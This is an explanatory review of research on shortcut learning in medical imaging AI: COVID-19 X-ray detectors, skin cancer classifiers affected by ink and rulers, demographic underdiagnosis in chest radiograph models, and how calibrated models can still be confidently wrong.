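In 2020 many research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on infected patients' images from one source and uninfected patients' images from another. Any systematic difference between the sources then predicts the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated what networks learn from such data.

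According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, developers had typically released instructions for building their models instead of the trained models, so the team built a representative network and hundreds of variants. They used two datasets:

- Dataset I imitated the published work. Its 408 positive images came from journal figures and websites, and its 112,120 negative images came from ChestX-ray14.
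- Dataset II came from one region of Spain. It had 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative images from PadChest, an older collection from a single hospital.

Networks trained on Dataset I did very well on new images from the same dataset but lost about half of their predictive performance on Dataset II, which came from Spain. The researchers had expected Dataset II to contain fewer shortcuts, yet networks trained on it also did much worse on Dataset I.

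They considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks, which might be less prone to learning shortcuts, showed the same gap. The gap also remained when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This check was needed because journal figures might show unusually obvious disease, whereas a patient with a positive laboratory test may have clear lungs.

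To find out what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted side markers, arrows, the image edges or the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19.

They also trained a generative adversarial network to make negative radiographs look positive and positive ones look negative. In such a network, one part alters images while another is trained to tell the altered images from real ones. The network made the lungs denser or clearer, which reflects a real sign of the disease, but it also added or deleted markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, so the alterations must have included most of the features the classifiers relied on. This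 does not show how much each alteration contributed.

The team edited images by hand to get more direct evidence. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image and measured the change in the log odds of COVID-19, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. The log odds rose by 13.85 for the negative image and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's log odds more than the marker swap had, and none lowered the positive image's log odds as much.

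Patients in the positive images also tended to have their shoulders near the top of the frame. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners raised its log odds of being classified as positive by 6.57.

An increase of 13.85 is enough to raise a predicted probability from 0.1% to 99.9%. A marker with no medical meaning could therefore change a prediction from near-certain health to near-certain disease, and a referral rule based on softmax confidence would not catch the error. But these figures describe individual edited images, and the researchers did not measure how often the networks were confidently wrong on real ones. Ghoshal and Tucker designed one of the imitated detectors to estimate its own uncertainty, but the researchers did not test such estimates in their audit.

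Few patients are likely to have been harmed. DeGrave thought clinical use of these models was "rare or nonexistent". But the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the team worked, reported that at least one detector, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research.

### Contrast and sharpness

Cropping can remove a marker, but not the differences in contrast and sharpness that come from the scanner, its settings and the processing software. These differences are hard to remove without damaging the signs of disease, which also consist of variations in brightness and fine detail.

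Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, devised a way to check a dataset for these two properties before training a disease model on it. They randomly divided 46,894 chest radiographs labelled as normal into two halves and altered the contrast or sharpness of one half. They then trained a network, which they called a shortcut detective, to separate the halves. It could learn only the alteration, because neither half contained disease.

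The researchers tested the detectives on COVID-19 images from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where the positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals over the same months. The detectives could barely separate the two groups (AUC 0.47 to 0.56), but separated them perfectly once the researchers altered one group's contrast or sharpness.

On COVIDx, a public dataset widely used to train COVID-19 detectors, image sharpness separated positive from negative cases with an AUC of 0.84, and contrast did so with an AUC of 0.81. On three datasets assembled by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. One of the three was a Spanish collection related to the one DeGrave and colleagues used, but its positive and negative cases came from the same group of hospitals.

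Zhang and colleagues then trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images. The COVIDx classifier had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test set and 0.57 to 0.61 on the three medically assembled datasets. The Henry Ford classifier had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on the other three. Choosing between them by internal results would have meant picking the one that did much worse on outside data. The two training sets also differed in other ways, so contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole gap.

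### What external validation can miss

The Henry Ford classifier's steady results are encouraging, but they do not prove that it was detecting signs of COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. In their study, networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) in images from both datasets. The difference in patients' positioning also appeared in both. If such a feature occurs with COVID-19 everywhere, a model that relies on it will do well on external data.

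They conclude that real signs of disease account for less than half of their networks' performance. This is plausible, but it is an inference, because they measured the half that disappeared on external data but didn't measure how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts.

Zech and colleagues describe the same danger with chest drains. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a classifier that uses drains as its cue could pass an external test and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained networks on Stanford images and tested them on NIH images, the networks did much worse on collapsed lungs without drains.

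External performance can also fall for reasons other than shortcuts, such as fainter signs of disease or different labelling rules. Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained on noisy labels might even do better elsewhere if a doctor had selected clear examples for the external test. External validation is good at exposing shortcuts peculiar to one hospital, but it is of little use for finding those common to all hospitals. Matched controls and swapped markers can expose both kinds if someone has recorded the feature or thought to test it.

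### Findings since 2025

Networks can identify the source of a chest radiograph almost perfectly, even after obvious clues are removed. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, sampled 100,000 images from each of four public collections: ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, PadChest and MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a hospital in Boston. They standardized the images' size and format, cropped them to the lungs and covered the upper corners, where markers usually appear. A convolutional network still identified the collection with an F1 score of 99.3% (F1 is a kind of average of sensitivity and positive predictive value). It scored 99.0% when only lung and heart tissue was visible.

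Shuffling patches of the cropped images reduced the score only to 97.8%, but shuffling every pixel reduced it to 62.5%. The clues therefore lie mainly in fine texture and brightness rather than anatomy. A vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, scored 95.4% on the unshuffled images. The convolutional network still scored 96.0% when its training combined random changes to brightness and texture with image blending.

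Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, obtained a similar result for the same four collections and also tested disease classifiers. They trained seven convolutional network designs on each collection to recognize five diseases and the absence of any finding. One network trained on PadChest had an average AUC of 0.94 on new PadChest images, 0.81 on ChestX-ray14, 0.65 on CheXpert and 0.58 on MIMIC-CXR. No design was consistently robust. With thresholds chosen on the original collection, most networks flagged nearly everyone in a new collection, so sensitivity was very high and specificity very low.

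Hospital traces may not be the only cause of the low external AUCs. Many were close to 0.5, well below those Zech and colleagues had found, and errors in the labels may have contributed. Two radiologists who checked samples from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. Neither 2025 study proves that a disease classifier used the traces that another network could detect.

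Pedersen and colleagues tested whether the type of scanner affected the confidence of MedCLIP, the image-text model they had tested for reliance on drains. They trained probes on PadChest images from two makes of scanner. The final probe for an enlarged heart was overconfident on images from both, with no real difference between them. But the condition was about equally common on the two scanners (8.7% and 9.3% of training images), so even a model prone to shortcuts would have gained little from recognizing the scanner.

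Pneumothorax was a better test because it was nearly eight times as common on one scanner as on the other. But the test set contained only four cases from the scanner where it was rarer, too few for a useful comparison. The confidence figures had the same limitation as those for drains. None of these studies of hospital and scanner marks reports how often a confidence threshold would have caught the errors.

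## Rulers, ink and surrounding skin in skin cancer classifiers

When a mole worries dermatologists, they often photograph it with a ruler beside it to record its size, or with purple ink on the skin to show where to take a biopsy. In a survey at Northwestern University that Dermatology Times reported, 92% of the dermatology staff and trainees carried a ruler, though only 12 took part. Dermatologists are less likely to measure or mark moles that look harmless, so in a large collection of clinic photographs, both rulers and ink tend to appear with cancer.

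A ruler or an ink mark, like a chest drain, therefore shows that a doctor was already concerned. These marks are far easier to experiment with, because anyone can photograph a mole, draw on the skin around it and photograph it again, while a drain cannot be inserted just to test a network.

### The source of the ruler story

In 2017 a Stanford team published a skin cancer classifier in *Nature*. They had trained it on nearly 130,000 images, and it performed about as well as 21 dermatologists. The original claim about rulers was much more modest than the version people often repeat, in which the network detected rulers instead of cancer.

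The ruler finding comes from *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page commentary in which members of the same group responded to two letters. The wording quoted in Cancer World's *Artificial intelligence for skin cancer diagnosis from science fiction to reality* is cautious. The group "noted that the algorithm appeared more likely" to call a lesion malignant if the image contained a ruler. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist who worked on both papers, explained in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor* that this was because images with rulers in their dataset were, on average, more likely to show cancer.

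Neither statement includes numbers, such as the share of images with rulers or the change in the classifier's output, or compares the same lesion with and without a ruler. The remark is a plausible observation by people who knew the model well, but it is not a measurement and does not imply that the network ignored the lesion.

### Ink on the same 130 lesions

Winkler and colleagues at Heidelberg University ran the missing comparison, first with ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin.

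The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas). They then marked the skin with gentian violet, a surgical ink, and photographed the lesions again. They made a third set by manually cropping the ink out of the marked images.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Benign moles flagged, out of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
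| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink raised the network's melanoma scores, and the number of false alarms more than tripled. Because the lesions were the same with and without ink, differences between patients can't explain the change. Saliency maps also highlighted the blue markings.

The AUC fell much less than the specificity. Ink raised the scores of melanomas as well as moles, so most melanomas still ranked above most moles. But every lesion in the marked set had ink around it, and a clinic would submit a mixture of marked and unmarked lesions. If only the moles had ink, their scores alone would rise, and the AUC would presumably fall further.

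The cropped images produced 14 fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, so cropping did more than undo the effect of the ink. Something in the surrounding skin, or the tighter framing of the lesion, must also have affected the scores.

A patient with a marked mole risks an unnecessary operation, whereas the risk with chest drains was a missed diagnosis. A network that associates ink with melanoma might also miss melanomas without it, but this one found 22 of the 23 unmarked melanomas. With so few cancers, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 79% to 99%.

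Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common around melanomas in the training images. The model and its training data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check this. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) showed that such an imbalance can be enough to bias a classifier. They took public images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), removed those of benign lesions with ink and duplicated those of malignant lesions with ink. A network trained on this skewed collection showed a similar level of bias on the Heidelberg photographs. The experiment supports the explanation but does not prove that the commercial network acquired its bias this way.

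### Scale bars and dark corners

The Heidelberg group next tested how rulers affect Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021, *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*). They again used images of 107 moles and 23 melanomas, and digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to copies of each image. According to Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, the group had checked that added bars had much the same effect as real ones.

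Without a scale bar, specificity was 87.9%. Four of the six scale bar designs reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%. With the worst design, the network flagged all 107 benign moles. It still missed at least one melanoma, because sensitivity was at most 95.7% with any bar. Two designs also significantly reduced the AUC from 0.953, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is barely better than chance.

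This is much better evidence that a ruler can change a diagnosis than the Stanford remark. It also shows that the effect depends on the ruler's design. Two of the six designs caused no significant loss of specificity, so a developer who tested only one of those would have concluded that scale bars were harmless.

A third experiment tested the effect of the dark rim that a dermatoscope's round tube can leave in the corners of an image. In *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021) added small, medium and large dark corners to images of 173 benign and 60 malignant lesions. Small and medium corners made little difference. Large ones reduced specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%, raising the number of false alarms from six to 21, while the AUC stayed at 0.96.

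If every image had large dark corners, a clinic could correct for them by raising the threshold. If only some did, a higher threshold would risk missing melanomas in the others.

### What the artefacts do to confidence

Most of the chest drain studies measured accuracy but not confidence. In the ink and dark corner experiments, the network's malignancy score rose, so its softmax confidence also changed.

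Suppose ink raises a benign mole's score from 0.30 to 0.90. At the threshold of 0.5 that Sies and colleagues used, the prediction changes from "benign" with 70% confidence to "malignant" with 90% confidence. A rule that refers predictions below 80% confidence to a dermatologist would miss this error, even though it would have referred the correct prediction.

A smaller rise, or a lower starting point, can have the opposite effect. If ink moves a score from 0.05 to 0.45, the prediction is still "benign" but its confidence falls from 95% to 55%, so the case goes to a dermatologist. Specificity depends on how many benign lesions cross the threshold, not how far past it they score, so a clinic can't use it to work out how many of the extra false alarms a referral rule would have stopped.

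### Skin colour, hair and texture

Ink and rulers are easy to see, but networks may also rely on features that nobody has thought to list. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), researchers removed diagnostic information, including lesion borders, from images. Performance fell, but they judged that it was still inflated and suspected that the network was using traces of how the images had been taken. This kind of test can suggest that such traces exist, but it doesn't identify them.

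In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues tried to identify the image features that influenced five classifiers. The team included all three researchers who conducted the COVID-19 audit. The classifiers were DeepDerm, a reproduction of the 2017 Stanford classifier from its original training data; ModelDerm, an academic model; Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps; and a model that imitated the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition.

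For each classifier, the researchers trained a generative model to turn a photograph into two near-copies, called counterfactuals, one that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant. The generative model had to keep the copies realistic and change only features that pushed the classifier's output in the intended direction. Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of pairs, without knowing which copy was which, and wrote down every difference they noticed.

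The most common difference was in the pigment of the lesion. Darker pigment usually made a classifier more likely to predict melanoma, as it would a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type its developers had not used in training. The classifiers also responded to other recognized signs, such as the number of colours in a lesion. But several features of the surrounding skin mattered too:

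| Feature of the surrounding skin | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
| Pinker colour | More benign or more malignant, depending on the classifier |
| Hair | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in ordinary photographs |
| Visible skin grooves | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
| Brown spots | More benign or more malignant, depending on the classifier |
| Darker colour | More malignant in ordinary photographs |

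Not all of these are clearly shortcuts. Brown spots can reflect past sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, and hair can indicate where on the body a lesion is. Darker surroundings are harder to interpret because shadow, camera settings and the patient's skin tone could all produce them. The counterfactuals do not separate these causes.

Pinkness is a clearer case, because the change in colour often extended evenly across the whole image, as a change in lighting would. DeGrave and colleagues tested its effect by shifting the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images. A pinker tint made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, enough to lower a score from 0.60 to 0.43. A different lamp or a camera's automatic colour correction could therefore alter a diagnosis, and adjusting the light to suit one classifier might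 make another worse.

The audit also included a melanoma that ModelDerm had classified as benign. In the version it classified as malignant, the lesion was paler, the skin was redder and there was less hair. All three features changed together, so the comparison does not show how much the hair contributed to the error.

The dermatologists' counts show how often they noticed a feature changing, not how strongly it affects the output. A subtle change that people overlook could matter more than an obvious one. The method also gives little information about features that rarely appear in the images. Its main strength is that the dermatologists could report anything they saw, whereas the experiments with ink and scale bars each tested a feature that researchers already suspected.

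### Multimodal models

Large multimodal models accept images and text together and answer in text, so a user can ask one whether a lesion is malignant. Xu and colleagues (2025) found that adding worked examples to such a prompt made GPT-4o more accurate for patients with darker skin but less accurate for those with lighter skin. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for visual features that might explain this. Their method needs access to a model's internal calculations, which companies don't provide for commercial models, so they studied OpenFlamingo, a family of small open models, one of which showed the same pattern.

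Their method tests a vocabulary of 20,000 common English words plus dermatological terms. A separate image-text model first scores how well each word matches each photograph. Linear regression then finds the direction in OpenFlamingo's internal activations that best corresponds to each word. Finally, the researchers calculate how much a small step in that direction would change the answer:

ψₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇S(aᵢ) · vₖ

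Here aᵢ is the set of activations for photograph i, vₖ is the direction for word k, and S is the log probability of the answer "malignant", averaged over that answer's tokens. The gradient ∇S measures how S responds to small changes in the activations. A positive ψₖ means that more of the concept named by word k makes "malignant" more likely.

Janizek and colleagues first tried the method on artificial images of simple shapes. They trained models on images in which one feature went with the wrong label, then reversed that association in the images used for the audit. The method identified the feature's true effect on the model in 92% of 60 trials, compared with 18% for an approach that looked only for correlations between features and answers. The new method failed for features defined by position, such as an object on the left or right, so it could overlook a mark whose position matters.

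On skin photographs, "tattoo" and "purpura" (bleeding under the skin) were among the concepts that most increased the probability of malignancy. The photographs that best matched these words mostly showed blue or purple surgical ink. To confirm the effect, the researchers drew purple dots on computer-generated pictures of plain skin. The dots made "malignant" more likely on both light and dark skin when the prompt contained no worked examples, but only on dark skin when it included some.

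The same model can therefore depend on ink with one prompt but not another, so audit results from one prompt may not apply to the next. The researchers hypothesize that the example photographs contained different amounts of ink for different skin types.

A second OpenFlamingo model gave lower probabilities of malignancy when the background was a face, neck or scalp instead of plain skin. Janizek and colleagues warn that the model could therefore miss cancers on those parts of the body. These tests also used generated pictures, so they show the direction of the effect but not how many real melanomas the model would miss.

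The team also had a model separate normal from abnormal chest radiographs in CheXpert. One of the top-ranked concepts was "wiring", which matched images with pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Janizek and colleagues call this an obvious shortcut, because the wires show that doctors thought the patient was ill. The evidence is weaker than for ink, since it comes from the ranking and example images. The task was also so broad that a pacemaker arguably does make a radiograph abnormal, though a wire would be no evidence of a specific condition such as a collapsed lung.

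## Race, sex and age as shortcuts

A patient's age, sex or race can act as a shortcut, like a ruler or a chest drain, when a disease is more common in some groups than in others. Age can be a legitimate clue, and doctors use it too. But a network that associates a disease with old age may miss it in young patients. Some differences between groups in the training data also reflect how doctors diagnosed the patients rather than how often they were ill.

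### How a characteristic can enter a diagnosis

Many chest X-ray datasets have a "no finding" label for images without any of the listed diseases. In CheXpert, this label applies to 9% of Black women over 40 and 21% of Black women under 40, as Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker point out in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022). Suppose one woman from each group has an X-ray with the same appearance, and this appearance is four times as common in healthy patients as in ill ones. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of being healthy in each group by four:

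- Over 40: 4 × 0.09 / 0.91 = 0.40, a probability of 28%
- Under 40: 4 × 0.21 / 0.79 = 1.06, a probability of 52%

With a threshold of 50%, a network that uses age would label only the younger woman healthy. Both probabilities are right on average for such patients, but the network would still miss some ill young women whom it would have flagged if they had been older.

Biased labels can do more damage. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, their reports will describe more of that group's sick patients as healthy, and labels taken from those reports will repeat the errors. A network that can recognize the group may learn to miss the disease in the same way, and the probabilities of disease it predicts for that group will then be too low.

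### Recognizing race from scans

Radiologists cannot reliably tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but neural networks can, as Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues showed in *Reading Race* (2021). The study is better known by the name of Judy Gichoya, first author of the 2022 version in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The team trained networks on each of three collections of chest X-rays to predict whether patients described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The AUCs were 0.96 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection and 0.89 to 0.98 on patients from the other two. Similar networks also predicted race from chest CT scans and neck X-rays.

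The researchers tested several possible explanations. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and disease labels alone reached at most 0.61. Capping the brightness of the images, to hide differences in bone density, barely affected the networks' performance. A network given only the top left ninth of each image still had an AUC of 0.87.

The team never found the source of the signal. They doubted that scanner settings and technicians' habits could fully explain it, because the networks also worked at other hospitals. More recent work gives such factors greater weight. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that the radiographic view contributes a lot to race recognition. *RadDiff* (2026) compared radiographs that a classifier had confidently assigned to White or Asian patients, and attributes the classifier's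 success largely to non-biological factors such as how the images were taken.

Banerjee and colleagues also examined a network trained only to detect disease. They froze it, replaced its final layer and trained the new layer to predict race, which it did with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86. They concluded that disease networks are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions. The experiment shows that the network's features encode race, meaning they contain information about it, but not that the network uses this information to diagnose disease.

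### Which patients the classifiers missed

Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CheXclusion*, looked for differences in sensitivity between groups of patients. They trained convolutional networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and all three combined. For each label, they calculated the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest sensitivity, then averaged the gaps across labels.

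| Patients grouped by | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 7.2 points | 6.2 points | 19.0 points | 4.5 points |
| Age | 24.5 points | 27.0 points | 41.3 points | 21.5 points |
| Race | 22.6 points | No data | No data | No data |
| Insurance | 10.0 points | No data | No data | No data |

In MIMIC-CXR, the networks were less sensitive for women than for men on 10 of 13 labels. They were also less sensitive for Hispanic patients than for the median racial group on 9 labels, and less sensitive for patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, than for the median insurance group on 10.

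These averages probably exaggerate the gaps. Chance alone will produce a gap between the best and worst of several groups, especially when some groups are small. For emphysema in ChestX-ray14, the gap between age groups was 100 points, which means the network found every case in one group and none in another. A gap that large almost certainly reflects a handful of patients. The combined dataset had the smallest gaps, which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest is because mixing sources reduces bias in how the data were collected, but larger groups may also help to explain it.

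Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, then measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of images with disease that a network labels "no finding". In MIMIC-CXR, this rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Black patients under 20.

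CheXpert also had higher rates for women and younger patients. In ChestX-ray14 the rates were highest for men and for patients over 80, but the oldest group was very small, and the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying.

The groups with more underdiagnosis had fewer false positives, in which a network labels a healthy patient as diseased. Random noise would have increased both kinds of error, so the researchers concluded that the networks selectively underdiagnosed these groups. The problem has also appeared in newer models trained on images and text. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that one such model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 in MIMIC-CXR differed by about 20 percentage points.

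### Other explanations for the same gaps

Bernhardt and colleagues replied that the 2021 study could not establish that the networks were biased. If groups differ in age or in how common each disease is, a single threshold will give them different error rates, even when the signs of disease mean the same thing in every group. Correct and incorrect "no finding" results can then rise together, the pattern Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had interpreted as selective underdiagnosis. Developers can correct such differences by resampling the data or adjusting thresholds. But if the labels themselves understate disease in one group, the images probably need relabeling.

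Faulty labels can also make a biased network look fair. Suppose doctors overlooked disease in 20 patients in the test set and recorded "no finding". A network that has learned to repeat their mistakes will score 20 out of 20 on these patients, while one that finds the disease will score zero. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had acknowledged that their labels might contain doctors' biases. The labels were also noisy. CheXpert's "no finding" label had an F1 score of just 0.76 when compared with radiologists' own annotations.

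Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, examined whether a network that encodes race necessarily uses it. A network's final layer sets how much weight each feature gets, so features that could reveal race may have no influence on a diagnosis. They used CheXpert to repeat the frozen-network test from *Reading Race*. Features from a disease network predicted race with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80. But features from a network trained only on everyday photographs did almost as well (0.77 to 0.79), and even those from a network with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75. A positive result therefore cannot show that a network learned about race while training to detect disease, let alone that it uses race.

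At a threshold where the disease networks wrongly cleared 20% of ill patients overall, they wrongly cleared about 23% of ill Black patients in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test sets so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates, the "no finding" gaps almost disappeared. Differences in age and disease rates therefore account for much of the racial gap in "no finding". For pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, sensitivity was still lower for Black patients in both datasets, and the AUC was also lower in CheXpert. Age has to be considered separately, because younger patients' features tended to cluster with those of patients labelled "no finding".

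Two kinds of test would help separate these explanations. In the first, researchers compare patients of similar age and with similar disease, using diagnoses confirmed by experts or later outcomes. A gap that persists cannot come from differences in age or disease, or from faulty labels. In the second, they reduce the information a network has about a characteristic such as race, but leave the patients and labels unchanged. If the errors change, the network was probably using that information or something closely tied to it. Glocker and colleagues' resampling is a version of the first test, but it kept the original labels.

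### Stronger encoding and larger gaps

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR with different training methods and settings. They measured how well each network's features predicted age, race and sex, and compared this with the gaps between groups in how often it missed disease. Some gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

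Networks that encoded a characteristic more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. This is stronger evidence than a single network could provide, but another property of the networks could have affected both encoding and errors.

The training methods provide more direct evidence. Some gave extra weight to groups with high error rates, while others penalized features that revealed a patient's group. An ordinary network for detecting an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap in the rate of missed cases between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Methods of both kinds closed this gap with little loss of AUC. Penalizing features that reveal a patient's group resembles the second test above, although it may also remove real signs of disease that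 accompany age.

For "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger differences in calibration, which makes their confidence scores harder to compare across groups.

Yang and colleagues next tested the networks on data from other hospitals. Overall AUC on the original data predicted AUC on the new data well, but the size of a gap on the original data did not reliably predict its size on the new data. In five of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, networks with smaller gaps on the original data tended to have larger gaps on the new data. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak.

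A correction can fail in this way because moving a model to a new hospital changes its performance more for some groups than for others. One ordinary network trained on CheXpert underdiagnosed men and women about equally. On MIMIC-CXR, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of about 3 points that nothing in the CheXpert results had indicated.

Choosing the network that encoded the least about patients' demographic characteristics led, on average, to smaller gaps between patient groups on outside datasets than choosing the network with the smallest gap on the original dataset. This result is less certain for race, because CheXpert was the only outside dataset that recorded it.

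### Shared thresholds and erased characteristics

Two studies from 2026 help separate the effect of a threshold from the effect of encoding. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) built 117 chest X-ray classifiers by attaching simple final layers to nine existing networks. Each classifier used one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of diseased images in the validation data.

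In pooled data from different hospitals, the median gap in false-positive rate between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates was 21 percentage points. Part of this gap came from differences between the hospitals, since all the Hispanic patients were from MIMIC-CXR and most of the Asian patients were from CheXpert. Within a single hospital, the median gap was 12 points in MIMIC-CXR and 6 in CheXpert. The gap was statistically significant for 107 classifiers in MIMIC-CXR and 54 in CheXpert. No classifier had a significant racial difference in AUC within either hospital.

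These results suggest that the classifiers rank patients about equally well within each racial group but give some groups higher scores overall. The study could have missed modest differences in AUC, of up to about 0.08 in MIMIC-CXR. If a group's scores are too low, its missed cases also fall further below the threshold, so the classifier seems more confident that those patients are healthy. Lotfinia and colleagues did not measure this effect.

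Adjusting thresholds might therefore reduce the racial gaps without retraining, but the study does not explain why the scores differ. The gap in false positives remained significant for 88 classifiers among patients from the same hospital, with the same radiograph view and in the same age band. Adjusting thresholds would often not be enough to fix the age gaps, because AUC also differed significantly between age groups within hospitals for 64 classifiers.

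Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, came closer to directly testing whether classifiers use the demographic information they encode. They took image features from two existing networks, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, and removed the information a linear model could use to predict age, sex or race. They then trained new classifiers on the altered features, using CheXpert.

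With the original BiomedCLIP features, the underdiagnosis rate was 16.7 points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group. Erasing information about race, sex and age from the features cut this gap to 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The AUC dropped by only 0.01 to 0.02. This is good evidence that the original classifiers used information related to age, although the effect of each characteristic can't be isolated because all three were erased together. With BiomedCLIP, however, patients over 80 went from slightly less underdiagnosis than the largest age group to slightly more.

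The results for race were inconclusive. With BiomedCLIP, the gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no change. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell only from 10.6 to 9.6 points. More flexible models could still recover some information about race after the erasure, so the small change with RAD-DINO does not rule out that the classifiers were using race.

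## Why confidence stays high when a shortcut misleads

A misleading shortcut can raise a classifier's confidence in a wrong answer, as with the inked mole. This can happen even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

### A calibrated model that misses every untreated case

In this invented example, 5% of the patients in a training population have a pneumothorax. Drains appear on 80% of the radiographs with a pneumothorax and 5% of those without. A faint sign at the edge of the lung appears on 60% of the radiographs with a pneumothorax and 20% of those without, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the sign is equally common in those with and without a drain.

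For a patient with the sign and no drain, Bayes' rule gives the odds of a pneumothorax as

(0.05 / 0.95) × 3 × (0.20 / 0.95) = 0.033

which is a probability of 3.2%. If a network learns all these proportions exactly and uses a threshold of 50%, it will treat 100,000 such patients as follows:

| Radiograph | Patients with pneumothorax | Patients without | Probability of pneumothorax | Prediction and confidence |
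|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain and lung sign | 2,400 | 950 | 71.6% | Pneumothorax, 71.6% |
| Drain only | 1,600 | 3,800 | 29.6% | No pneumothorax, 70.4% |
| Lung sign only | 600 | 18,050 | 3.2% | No pneumothorax, 96.8% |
| Neither | 400 | 72,200 | 0.6% | No pneumothorax, 99.4% |

The network is perfectly calibrated on this population. It gives 18,650 patients a 3.2% probability of pneumothorax, and 3.2% of them have one. But it misses all 1,000 patients with an untreated pneumothorax, each time with at least 96.8% confidence.

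Suppose the hospital refers every prediction with confidence below 90% to a radiologist. This rule refers all 8,750 patients with drains and none of the patients without them. All the remaining errors are in patients with untreated collapsed lungs. The rule still appears to work well, because the error rate among the remaining cases is 1.1%, compared with 3.6% for the whole population before referral.

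Lowering the threshold for a pneumothorax to 3% would catch 600 of these patients but also add 18,050 false alarms among patients without drains. In this population, the absence of a drain is evidence against a pneumothorax.

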